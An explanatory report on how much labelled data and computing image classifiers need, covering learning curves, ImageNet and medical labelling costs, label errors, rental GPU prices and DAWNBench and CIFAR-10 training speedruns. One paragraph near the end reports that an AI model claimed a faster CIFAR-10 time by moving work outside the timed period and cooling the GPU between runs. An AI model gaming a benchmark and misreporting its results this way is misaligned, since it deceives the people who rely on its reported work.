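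Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020) found in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that image transformers became more accurate when trained on larger labelled datasets. A transformer with 307 million parameters reached 76.5% top-1 accuracy when trained on ImageNet-1k alone, 85.2% after pretraining on ImageNet's larger collection of 14 million images, and 87.1% after pretraining on JFT-300M. With ImageNet-1k alone, the transformers did worse than ResNets of comparable size. On random subsets of JFT-300M, a small transformer did much worse than ResNet-50 with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more. With the full dataset, transformers matched the ResNets' accuracy using a quarter to half of the computing.

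The crossover point depends on the training recipe, however, and much of the transformer's apparent need for data came from how Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it. In their comparison on subsets, they deliberately used the same settings at every size and added no extra protection against overfitting on the smaller ones. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient network design, another team soon challenged the idea that transformers must have huge datasets with a network called DeiT. *CoAtNet* (2021) lists DeiT's accuracy as 83.1% when trained on ImageNet-1k alone, compared with 77.9% for Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformer, which had the same 86 million parameters.

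Convolutional networks also perform better with very large datasets than the 2020 results suggested. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind pretrained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images. After fine-tuning, their best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 86.8% for the best published NFNet trained without the extra images. The extra images therefore removed about a quarter of the error. Transformers pretrained with similar amounts of computing had scored between 90.2% and 90.3%, and one pretrained with over twice as much had reached 90.45%.

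The comparison was imperfect because the transformer results came from other teams, who had used an earlier, 3-billion-image version of the dataset, and Smith and colleagues had to estimate how much computing those runs would have taken on their own hardware. Still, the similar results are good evidence that convolution doesn't limit a network's accuracy when data are plentiful. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion with ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network that equalled or beat transformers of similar size after pretraining on ImageNet's larger collection. CoAtNet, which combines convolution with a transformer's attention layers, reached 88.56% accuracy after pretraining on that collection, matching a transformer that had used a dataset 23 times larger.

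More recent comparisons start from pretrained networks, and neither convolutional networks nor transformers consistently do better. ConvNeXt outperformed a transformer on chest X-rays in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), and at spotting changes between satellite images in *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026). In *SpiderNets* (2025), which predicted how much fear a picture causes, transformers made better use of a few hundred labelled images, while convolutional networks could still improve somewhat with more. The old rule can reverse probably because a pretrained transformer has already learned from other images much of what convolution builds in.

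### Training from scratch with 30 to 80 images per category

Baidu's ImageNet curve makes training from scratch on a few dozen images per category look almost hopeless. That is partly because Hestness and colleagues had switched off weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Small datasets need a lot of weight decay to limit overfitting.

In *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021), Brigato, Barz and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on 50 images from each ImageNet category. They reached 45.0% accuracy by tuning only the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, while an earlier paper had reported 26.4% for the same network and number of images. On the Baidu curve, an improvement that large would take about two and a half times as many images.

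Their larger benchmark, *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022), compared default and tuned settings for ordinary training on five tasks. The accuracies below are averages over the categories, so common categories don't dominate.

| Task | Categories | Training images per category | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 50 | 46.5% | 55.2% |
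| Bird species | 200 | 30 | 53.2% | 70.8% |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 80 | 57.3% | 64.5% |
| Land cover in satellite images | 10 | 50 | 83.5% | 90.6% |
| Medieval handwriting | 12 | 50 | 48.1% | 70.2% |

Tuning raised the average accuracy from 57.7% to 70.2%. The benchmark also included ten methods designed for small datasets, all tuned with the same care. Only one, Harmonic Networks, clearly beat ordinary training, with an average of 74.0%. Its layers use preset wave patterns, like those used in image compression, so the network only has to learn how to combine them. Most of the other methods had looked good in their original papers because their inventors compared them with networks on default settings.

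Tuning reduced the need for labels but didn't remove it. An accuracy of 64.5% on seven kinds of skin lesion is far too low to rely on in a clinic. Brigato and colleagues also, in effect, replaced some labelled images with computing. Each search took 100 to 250 trial runs, although the program stopped poor ones early.

The test sets also had far more labelled images than most builders would have for testing. They held between 1,944 and 19,500 images, while four of the five training sets held 600 or fewer. If a builder can spare only 100 images for testing, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is too large to tell many of these methods apart.

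### Predicting how many images a task needs

A builder who has some labelled images can train on parts of them, fit a curve to the errors and extend it to the accuracy the task requires. Rearranging the power law gives the number of images for a target error e:

n = (a / (e − c))^(1/β)

The exponent 1/β magnifies small mistakes. If the target is 10% error, β is 0.3, and the builder assumes there is no floor when the true floor is 2%, the builder will need more than twice as many images as estimated. Misjudging β has a similar effect. Cutting the error to a quarter takes about 102 times the images at β = 0.30 but only 52 times at β = 0.35, and a handful of small training runs can easily fail to distinguish those two values.

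*How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) confirmed this weakness on a range of vision tasks. A power law could fit the measured accuracies well and still give a poor estimate of the dataset size needed. Other formulas didn't solve the problem. According to Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj's description of the results in *How much data do you need?* (2024), each formula almost always erred in the same direction, either overestimating or underestimating the number of images needed. It helped to apply a correction learned from earlier tasks and to collect the images in several rounds, making a new estimate after each.

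Collecting labelled images in rounds is more useful advice for someone with a single project, who has no earlier tasks to learn a correction from. After each round, they can measure some of the accuracy they would otherwise have to extrapolate. If their estimate of the images needed is too low, they have to label another round, whereas if it is too high, they pay for labels they didn't need.

Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj addressed a different gap, since the total number of images doesn't show how to divide them among the categories. They trained ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 with many different mixtures of categories. In the fitted curve, they replaced n with a weighted sum of the image counts for each category. The categories with the largest weights are those where extra images help most. The method needs many training runs (they used 30 mixtures at each dataset size), so it suits projects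 where labels cost much more than computing.

Early measurements can be more informative with a pretrained network. For chest X-rays, *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) found that the slope of the learning curve at about 50 images correlated strongly with the level at which performance plateaued. A builder could use that slope to learn early that a target is out of reach, but 50 images may not be as informative when training starts from random weights.

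### Choosing which images to label

A power law with a small exponent suggests that most images added to a large dataset give the network little new information. If a builder could identify the informative images in advance, the error might fall faster than the power law predicts.

Active learning chooses images for labelling as training proceeds. In *Learning From Less Data*, Kaushal, Doctor and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on a small labelled set, then picked out the unlabelled images it was least certain about. Many of these images resembled each other, so the researchers selected a varied or representative group, had people label it, and trained again. Choosing images for variety added 2 to 3 points of accuracy over existing methods, mainly when labelled data were scarce.

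Sorscher and colleagues went further in 2022, arguing that good selection could in theory make the error fall exponentially with the number of images kept. Each halving of the error would then take a fixed number of extra images, rather than multiplying the whole dataset by a fixed factor. According to Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj's summary, this requires reliably ranking the images by usefulness and discarding a larger share of them as the original collection grows. It is best to keep the hard examples when the collection is large and the easy ones when it is small.

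In the experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, error fell faster than a power law, but the reduction in images needed for ImageNet was modest. With a ranking that needed no labels, 20% of the images could be dropped without losing accuracy. On the Baidu curve, dropping the same share at random would raise top-1 error by about 7% of its value, for example from 22.5% to 24.1%. However, the ranking relied on a network already pretrained on ImageNet to identify similar images.

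Selection helps most when unlabelled images are plentiful and labels are expensive, as with footage from a car's cameras. It does little for a hospital with only 300 scans of a rare disease, because there are no surplus images to leave out.

### Why no number of images per category holds

Builders often look for a rule, such as 1,000 images per category. The ImageNet results show how strongly any such number depends on the accuracy required. Starting from the 55% error that Brigato and colleagues measured at 50 images per category, and assuming β = 0.309 with no floor, the requirements are:

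| Target top-1 error | Images per category |
|---|---|
| 55% | 50 |
| 27.5% | about 470 |
| 13.8% | about 4,400 |

This rough calculation combines two separate experiments, but its prediction is close to one measured result. For the full ImageNet-1k, with about 1,280 images per category, it predicts an error of 20%. Sun and colleagues measured 22.5% with a somewhat larger network.

The number of labelled images needed depends as much on the task as on the target accuracy. With tuned settings, 50 images per category gave 90.6% accuracy on satellite images but 55.2% on tiny pictures of everyday objects, although both tasks had ten categories. Fields and forests differ in colour and texture almost everywhere in an image, while a small picture of a cat may differ from one of a dog in only a few pixels. The satellite images also recorded 13 bands of light instead of the usual three, and in an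 earlier test the extra bands had raised accuracy by 9.5%. Better measurements of each scene can therefore partly replace additional labelled scenes.

The number of images per category also leaves out what a network can learn from the other categories. The bird network had only 30 images per species but about 6,000 in total, and pictures of one species can help it learn features, such as beaks and wings, that it needs to recognise the others. Someone building a network for two categories with 30 images each has only 60 images to train it on.

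## What do labels cost and who can obtain them?

The cost of a training set is the number of images multiplied by the price of labelling each one, and that price varies widely. Almost anyone can tell a cat from a lorry in a second or so, but grading a photograph of the retina requires a doctor, and doctors often disagree on the grade. For some categories, developers can't get enough images at any price.

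### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet is a well-documented case of large-scale labelling. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) divide the work into choosing categories, collecting candidate images and checking those images, and call the checking the hardest part.

ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and arranges nouns from general to specific, so that "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they also added words from the broader category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave over 10,000 candidates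 per category on average, not counting duplicates. They needed that many because only about 10% of search results showed the right thing.

People then had to pick out the good tenth of the candidate images. In *Where have we been?*, a talk on the project's history, Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng (2017) say that the first plan relied on undergraduates. There were 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates in each. With three people checking every candidate at two images a second, the job would have taken 600 million seconds, which is 19 years for one person working day and night, or about 83 years at 2,000 hours a year. The team also considered having algorithms do part of the labelling, but decided that machine-made labels could only be as good as the best algorithms of the time.

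The third plan used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries narrowed about 160 million candidate images to about 14 million labelled ones.

The workers saw a set of candidate images with the definition of one category, and picked out the images that contained it rather than naming what they saw. A yes-or-no question is quick to answer and requires no knowledge of the other categories. But some workers ignored the instructions, and careful workers disagreed about the harder categories, so Deng and colleagues collected several votes per image. To decide how many votes were needed, they had at least ten workers vote on a random sample of images from each category. From those votes they estimated how likely an image was to belong to the category after any combination of yeses and noes.

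| Votes so far | Chance that it is a cat | Chance that it is a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |
| 2 no | 2% | 12% |

Workers then voted on each remaining image until the probability that its label was correct passed a set threshold. If the threshold were 95%, two yes votes would be enough for "cat", but three would not be enough for "Burmese cat". Fine distinctions therefore cost more even when each vote costs the same. An independent group checked a sample of 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the images were labelled correctly.

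### Training on unchecked labels

A builder could save the cost of voting by using the search results as they are. Yilmaz and Heckel (2020), in *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, tried this on 100 ImageNet categories. They searched the tags that Flickr users had attached to their photos and kept all 1.45 million results. Depending on the category, only 10% to 50% of the labels were correct. In a similar collection they made for CIFAR-10, the pictures labelled "dog" included a screenshot, a person and a wheel.

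Even so, a ResNet-50 trained on the Flickr images had a top-1 error of 10.56%, compared with 15% for the same network trained on ImageNet's 130,000 checked images of the same categories. This worked because a network learns correct labels, which follow consistent patterns, sooner than wrong ones. Yilmaz and Heckel stopped training after about 60 passes through the data, when the network had fitted nearly all the correct labels but few of the wrong ones.

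The larger number of images probably accounts for the improvement. On Baidu's learning curve, cutting the error from 15% to 10.56% takes about 3.1 times as many images, or about 400,000 correctly labelled images here. That would be 28% of the Flickr collection, well within the range of accuracy that Yilmaz and Heckel found. The curve describes all 1,000 categories, so this is only a rough check.

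The method won't work for every task. Yilmaz and Heckel chose categories with plenty of Flickr results and little overlap in meaning, and they got high error rates when categories overlapped. A builder also needs some clean labels to decide when to stop training and to measure the final error. Flickr's users had in effect labelled the images for free, and they are unlikely to do the same for images of cracks in turbine blades.

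### Images that need a specialist

Crowd voting corrects random slips but not mistakes that most of the voters share. The survey *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) gives the example of telling a violin from a viola, which may take detailed knowledge of instruments. Medical images are even harder to label.

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. Google sponsored the study, and several of the researchers had a patent pending on related methods. To label 128,175 images, they paid 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees in the United States, who worked between May and December 2015. Each image received three to seven gradings. The graders averaged 9,774 gradings each, or about 528,000 in total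 and about four per image. One person did 62,508, while half did about 2,000 or fewer.

The images needed repeated grading because ophthalmologists disagree, especially about patients who are ill. Eight ophthalmologists graded every image in one of the two test sets. All eight agreed on 85.6% of the images that did not warrant a referral, but on only 19.6% of those that did.

Gulshan and colleagues also found that more gradings per training image did not improve the network. But in the tuning set, the fifth of the images they used to measure performance and choose settings, performance fell by 36% when each image had one grading instead of an average of 4.5. A wrong label in the tuning set makes a correct answer count as a mistake, while a wrong training label has little effect among 100,000 others. The project would have needed about 210,000 gradings instead of 528,000 if it had used one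 grading per training image and kept the full number for the tuning set.

A later Google team, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), made use of this difference in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. They trained on more than 1.6 million retinal images, mostly using grades that a screening service had already assigned, because having US ophthalmologists relabel them all would have been "prohibitively expensive". Three retina specialists graded only the 3,737 tuning images and 1,958 test images, first separately and then by discussing every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

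Each specialist working alone had detected only 74% to 82% of the test-set cases which that consensus rated moderate or worse. A majority vote among the three detected 88%, and the other 12% were found only through discussion. In a separate comparison, the most common errors in the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists were missing microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and mistaking dust and lens marks for disease. Adding votes does little to correct such errors when all the graders tend to miss the same faint spots.

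Another retinal project needed a similar amount of work. In *Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model*, 21 ophthalmologists graded 66,790 photographs, passing each one from grader to grader until three gradings agreed. That took at least 200,000 gradings, or about 9,500 per ophthalmologist.

### Working out the cost

A builder can estimate the cost of labelling from five numbers:

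cost = (n / y) × v × t × w

Here n is the number of labelled images the builder wants, y is the share of candidate images that are usable, v is the number of votes per candidate, t is the time per vote, and w is the hourly pay.

Neither Deng and colleagues nor Gulshan and colleagues published their pay rates, so the amounts below are only illustrations. The crowd's cost is based on three votes per candidate, the reported average speed of ImageNet's workers (50 images a minute), and the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which Mechanical Turk doesn't guarantee. The ophthalmologists' cost is based on one minute per grading and $100 an hour, which is low for the United States.

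| | ImageNet-1k training set | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 1.28 million | 128,175 |
| Candidates per labelled image | 10 | 1 |
| Votes per candidate | 3 | 4.1 |
| Total votes | 38.4 million | 528,000 |
| Time per vote | 1.2 seconds | 1 minute |
| Total hours | 12,800 | 8,800 |
| Cost | $93,000 | $880,000 |
| Cost per labelled image | 7 cents | $6.87 |

On these assumptions, an expert's vote costs nearly 700 times as much as a crowd worker's. An expert-labelled image costs only about 95 times as much as a crowd-labelled one, because the crowd has to look through ten candidates to find one good picture.

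Few builders need a million images. A crowd could vote three times on each of 1,000 photographs of everyday objects in about an hour of total working time, or the builder could label them alone in an afternoon. For 1,000 retinal images, the same formula gives 69 hours of ophthalmologists' time and a cost of about $6,900. If β is 0.3, halving the error takes roughly ten times as many images, which would bring the total cost to nearly $69,000. Labels for specialist images can therefore be a serious expense even for a small project, while labels for everyday objects are a serious expense only for very large datasets.

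### Wrong labels in the test set

Even after several votes per image, some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, and estimates of how many differ widely. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 images from the contest's test set and found five errors, or 0.3%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that at least 6% of the 50,000 validation images are mislabelled. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) put that share at about 12% in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. The organisers had split the validation and test images at random, so the difference must come mainly from how the researchers checked the labels.

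Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to find images where a trained network's predictions conflicted with the label. They showed each of these 5,440 images to five crowd workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it, which gave 2,916 errors. The true number is probably higher, because nobody checked the other images. Two of the three researchers worked at Cleanlab, a company that makes software for finding label errors, so they had an interest in the problem looking serious. But Volkov and colleagues, at a Czech university, found twice as many errors.

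Seven trained annotators studied each group of related categories before labelling its images, and marked every object that stood out instead of only confirming or rejecting one suggested label. A third of the images contained objects from more than one category, and 3.8% contained none from any of the 1,000 categories. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper". An image search traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake was a sidewinder, an American species that a non-expert would find almost identical to the horned viper. Five workers who saw that picture next to the definition of a horned viper would probably all vote yes.

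Wrong test labels can lead a builder to choose the wrong network. Correcting ImageNet's labels did not change the ranking of the networks that Northcutt and colleagues compared, but the larger networks reproduced more of the labellers' systematic mistakes. If the share of mislabelled images had been 6% higher, the smaller ResNet-18 would have been more accurate than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

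The problem is worse in benchmarks made from images that earlier networks got wrong, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels in one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong. The estimate depends partly on a single volunteer, who missed 29% of the wrong labels among control images with known answers. Correcting for those misses raises the estimate to 44%.

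### What money can't buy

The cost formula applies only if the builder can get the images, and builders often can't get medical ones. Before Gulshan and colleagues could use theirs, clinics had to remove identifying details to meet US privacy rules, and an ethics board had to review the project. Google paid two Indian hospitals and the US screening service to extract, anonymise and transfer the images. Payment helped only because these organisations were willing to share patients' photographs, and a student or small company may not find a willing organisation.

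Rare categories are a problem even for a builder with good access to data. About a fifth of ImageNet's early categories had very few pictures, either because the web had few, as with the vespertilian bat, or because a photograph can't easily show the category, as with "two-year-old horse". Only 54 of the 8,788 routine screening images that Gulshan and colleagues used for testing showed severe retinopathy. At that rate, finding 1,000 severe cases would take about 163,000 images, and someone would have to grade them all to find the severe ones. The training set had a much higher share of severe cases because the researchers deliberately included more abnormal images, which requires a large archive to choose from.

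The largest collections of ordinary photographs belong to companies. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (Emam, Kondrich and colleagues, 2021) lists four large open image datasets with between 9 million and 126 million images. Google's private JFT-300M, which modestly improved ImageNet accuracy, had 300 million. Researchers had also used 3.5 billion Instagram pictures for pretraining, with users' hashtags as labels. Anyone can view those pictures on Instagram, but outside researchers can't download them in bulk to train a network. Most of the survey's authors worked at Scale AI, which sells data labelling, so their conclusion that human labels are "indispensable" deserves some caution, though the dataset sizes don't depend on that interest.

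Google and Instagram didn't have to pay workers to vote on each image's label, because the labels came from web pages and from the people using their services. A competitor could hire 49,000 crowd workers, as ImageNet's team did, but it couldn't get labels from Instagram's users. Such collections matter most for advanced research, and someone who wants to sort a few thousand photographs of their own products doesn't need them.

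### Machine labels in 2026

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, can now do much of the labelling that ImageNet's team gave to crowd workers. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared such models' labels with those of trained annotators. The annotators first relabelled the validation images in 625 ImageNet categories. The researchers then had them recheck images where GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, disagreed with the new labels, without telling them where each suggested label came from. In about half the cases, the annotators switched to GPT-4o's label or added it to their own.

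This test covered only disputed images, so it doesn't show the model was as accurate as the annotators overall. Across all the relabelled images, GPT-4o gave an acceptable answer 82% of the time. But it found many mistakes that careful people had missed, and newer models may well do better. Volkov and colleagues, from the same laboratory, concluded that people and models working together currently produce the best labels. They also warned that a model's suggestions may influence the people who see them.

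Using models alone to check labels is riskier. In one group of images in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the human annotator rejected 14 labels, but the two models used as judges agreed on rejecting only one of them. The sample is small, but a builder who had relied on those models would have kept nearly all the bad labels.

Machine labelling is cheap. In September 2026, *What automated image descriptions cost, at 5,000 objects and at 500,000* (Monk, 2026) compared prices for describing museum images. Describing 500,000 images cost $181 with an open model on a rented graphics processor, about $315 with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and about $2,575 with Anthropic's Claude, or roughly 0.04 to 0.5 cents per image. Microsoft's service was free for up to 5,000 images a month. These are one person's figures for written captions. Choosing a category takes a shorter answer, but a long list of categories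 would make the request longer.

At the wages assumed earlier, three crowd votes on an image of an everyday object cost about 0.7 cents. The most expensive model costs slightly less than that, and the cheapest costs about a twentieth as much. Even the most expensive model costs less than a thousandth of the $6.87 for a retinal image. However, the ImageNet comparisons are weak evidence of how accurately models would label specialist images. Kisel and colleagues left most wild animals out of their relabelling because telling similar species apart takes expert knowledge. Volkov and colleagues included them, but their annotators were not wildlife experts and had to rely on online references.

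A builder who uses a model to label specialist training images therefore still needs experts to label the test set. Otherwise, the test would only measure how often the new network agrees with the model that labelled the images. If three specialists each spent one minute per image on the 1,958 test images that Krause and colleagues used, the grading would take 98 hours of their combined time and cost about $9,800 at the assumed rate, excluding any time spent discussing disagreements.

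## What does the computing cost?

Training a standard convolutional network once on ImageNet-1k costs about $20 to $30 at late 2026 rental prices. A comparable result cost over $1,000 in 2017. A single run now costs far less than the $9,800 estimated for having three specialists grade a retinal test set, but most projects need more than one run, and the price rises steeply with the size of the network and the dataset.

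### Counting the arithmetic

A builder can estimate the computation before training starts:

training FLOP ≈ 3 × F × n × E

Here F is the number of arithmetic operations the network needs to score one image, n is the number of training images, and E is the number of epochs, or passes through the training set. Scoring an image, called the forward pass, takes F operations and backpropagation takes about 2F, so the formula multiplies F by three. At each layer, backpropagation calculates how the loss depends on the layer's weights, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs so that it can continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass.

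ResNet-50, which researchers often use as a yardstick, needs about 4.1 billion multiply-adds for a 224 × 224 image. A multiply-add is two operations, so F is 8.2 billion. A standard training run goes through ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million images 90 times:

3 × 8.2 × 10⁹ × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is about four times the estimate for AlexNet. Halving the height and width of the images would cut the total to roughly a quarter, and halving the number of epochs would halve it, though either change may lower accuracy. A smaller dataset also reduces the total. Someone with 5,000 images of their own could train for the same 90 epochs with less than a two-hundredth of the computation, at a cost of around 10 cents.

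### From arithmetic to dollars

NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU introduced in 2020, can do up to 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). At that speed, the ResNet-50 run would take two and a half hours. The median advertised price for renting an A100 was $1.94 an hour in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The run would therefore cost about $5.

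In practice a GPU runs well below its maximum speed, partly because it has to move numbers in and out of memory. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) showed this with ResNet-50 in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*. Splitting its layers into smaller ones that needed far fewer operations made the network slower. It became much faster when they removed batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers between layers, even though this hardly changed the number of operations.

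Measured training times give a more realistic speed. Jordan's *cifar10-airbench*, a collection of fast training programs, lists a standard ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10 that does 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations in seven minutes on an A100, which is about a quarter of the chip's maximum speed. Khandelwal and colleagues found that estimates based on maximum speed were six times too optimistic for language models trained with default software settings. With these two corrections, training ResNet-50 would take 10 to 15 hours and cost $20 to $30.

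The price also depends on where and when the builder rents. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists hourly rates from $1.49 to $6.98 for the H100, the A100's successor. Customers may pay less than the advertised price. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a transaction price of $2.74, compared with an advertised median of $3.53. Builders who let the provider interrupt their runs can rent A100s and similar chips for a little over half the usual price, by Sarı's figures, but they have to save their progress regularly.

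Rental prices have risen as well as fallen. Sarı's median for chips from before 2020 dropped from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Earlier in 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. Late in the year, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A price quoted a few months ago may therefore be much too high or too low.

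### The price of one ImageNet result

DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford University launched in 2017, shows how the price of training a network to a fixed accuracy changed. Entrants had to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and the organisers recorded the training time and, for rented machines, the price. The entries below come from the results table published by Stanford DAWN.

| Date | Network | Machine | Time | Price |
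|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | ResNet-152 | 8 K80 GPUs | 10 days 4 hours | $1,112.64 |
| January 2018 | ResNet-50 | 8 V100 GPUs | 14 hours 38 minutes | $358.22 |
| April 2018 | ResNet-50 | 8 V100 GPUs | 2 hours 57 minutes | $72.40 |
| February 2019 | ResNet-50 | 8 V100 GPUs | 1 hour 45 minutes | $42.66 |
| March 2020 | ResNet-50 | 8 V100 GPUs | 22 minutes | $7.43 |

The price fell by a factor of 150 in two and a half years, mostly because of better software and training recipes. The three entries from January 2018 to February 2019 used the same type of Amazon machine at the same hourly rate, yet the price fell by a factor of 8.4. The 2020 entry used a similar machine from Alibaba and trained nearly five times faster still. In total, faster training on V100s accounts for a factor of about 41. Moving from K80s to V100s and switching to a smaller network together account for a factor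 of about 3, and a lower hourly rate accounts for 1.2.

The factor of 150 exaggerates the progress somewhat, because the October 2017 entry was the organisers' own run, while later ones came from teams competing to cut the time or price. But Google also cut the training time for ResNet-50 on its Cloud TPU from 12 hours 27 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes between March and September 2018, with no change in the type of hardware listed.

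The April 2018 entry came from fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning, and its students. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), the group's own account, credits recent research rather than a large cluster, including work on a training schedule that reaches good accuracy in far fewer steps. The group also used progressive resizing, which starts training on small versions of the images and then moves to larger ones. The $25 in the title is about a third of the price in Stanford's table, probably because the group paid a discounted rate for machines that the provider could take back.

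Renting more machines saves time but not money. In September 2018 a team that included fast.ai's Jeremy Howard reached the target in 30 minutes for $48 with 32 GPUs, and in 19 minutes for $62 with 64. Using 128 GPUs saved only another 47 seconds and raised the price to $118. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) found that training on several processors could spend more than half its time exchanging data between them. Alibaba later handled this exchange much better, using 16 machines to train a network in 2 minutes 38 seconds for $14.42.

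DAWNBench's records end in March 2020, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recommends another benchmark, MLPerf, for later results. MosaicML's *Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive* describes an MLPerf entry that trained ResNet-50 to 75.9% top-1 accuracy in 23.8 minutes on eight A100s. At November 2026 prices, that run would cost about $6, and Alibaba's 22-minute run would cost about $3 because V100s rent for only $0.99 an hour. The two targets aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that ImageNet training hasn't become much cheaper since 2020.

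Electricity accounts for very little of the price. For a later MLPerf run of ResNet-50 on H100s, the computing company Firmus lists 2.37 kilowatt-hours for the whole job. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 36 cents.

### Recipes and software on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers can repeat a run many times and measure each improvement separately. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) started with a small convolutional network and a well-tuned training recipe, then added one change at a time. Every version in the table reaches 94% accuracy on one A100.

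| Change | Epochs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 45 | 18.3 |
| Calculate the first layer's filters from the images instead of learning them | 21 | 8.0 |
| Start later layers so that they pass on their inputs unchanged | 18 | 6.8 |
| Raise the learning rate for some of the biases | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Use Lookahead, which periodically averages earlier and later weights | 12 | 4.6 |
| Average the predictions for six versions of each test image | 10.8 | 4.2 |
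| Mirror each image in alternate epochs instead of at random | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Compile the program for the GPU | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The recipe changes made training 4.8 times faster, while the last step, compiling, changed only the software and cut the time by only 14%. Compiling also takes up to several minutes before the first run, so it saves time only for someone who plans to train many networks. Software settings can matter much more for larger networks.

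Earlier contest results also show how much computing a training recipe can save. In DAWNBench, David Page trained a network on one V100 in 79 seconds, less than half the time fast.ai had needed with eight V100s, which Lambda's *ResNet9* describes as a more than 16-fold improvement in efficiency. Jordan converts the final DAWNBench winner's time to about 32 seconds on an A100. Jordan later reduced the 3.29 seconds to 2.59, and a program from Hiverge took 1.98.

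In 2026 Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, cut the time to 1.83 seconds by applying progressive resizing to CIFAR-10, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post by the research group Fulcrum. The model had reported a shorter time, but it had moved some of the work outside the timed period and let the GPU cool before each run. Fulcrum removed these tricks and repeated the run 200 times to get the 1.83-second figure.

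At November 2026 prices, training on CIFAR-10 for 1.83 seconds on an A100 costs a tenth of a cent, compared with the 26 cents that fast.ai reported in 2018. Higher accuracy costs much more because it takes longer to reach. Jordan's 2024 programs took 10.4 seconds to reach 95% and 46.3 seconds to reach 96%, which is 14 times as long as for 94%.

### What the price of one run leaves out

DAWNBench calculates prices by multiplying the length of the final run by the machine's hourly rate, so they don't include runs that missed the target. When Coleman and colleagues repeated seven of the best ImageNet entries, most of them five times, five entries reached the 93% target every time. One of fast.ai's succeeded in four of five attempts, and another in only three. If a $48 run works 60% of the time, the average cost of a success is $80. Five attempts are too few to measure the success rates precisely,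 but both unreliable entries used progressive resizing, one of the techniques that made training faster.

Choosing the settings usually takes more computing than failures do. Buturović measured this in 2026 for image classifiers, in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*. Each search tried 50 combinations of settings on chest X-rays or skin lesions, or 30 on everyday images in 200 categories. The simplest method set aside a fifth of the labelled images to score every combination. Buturović then retrained the network once with the best settings, so a search of 50 combinations took 51 training runs.

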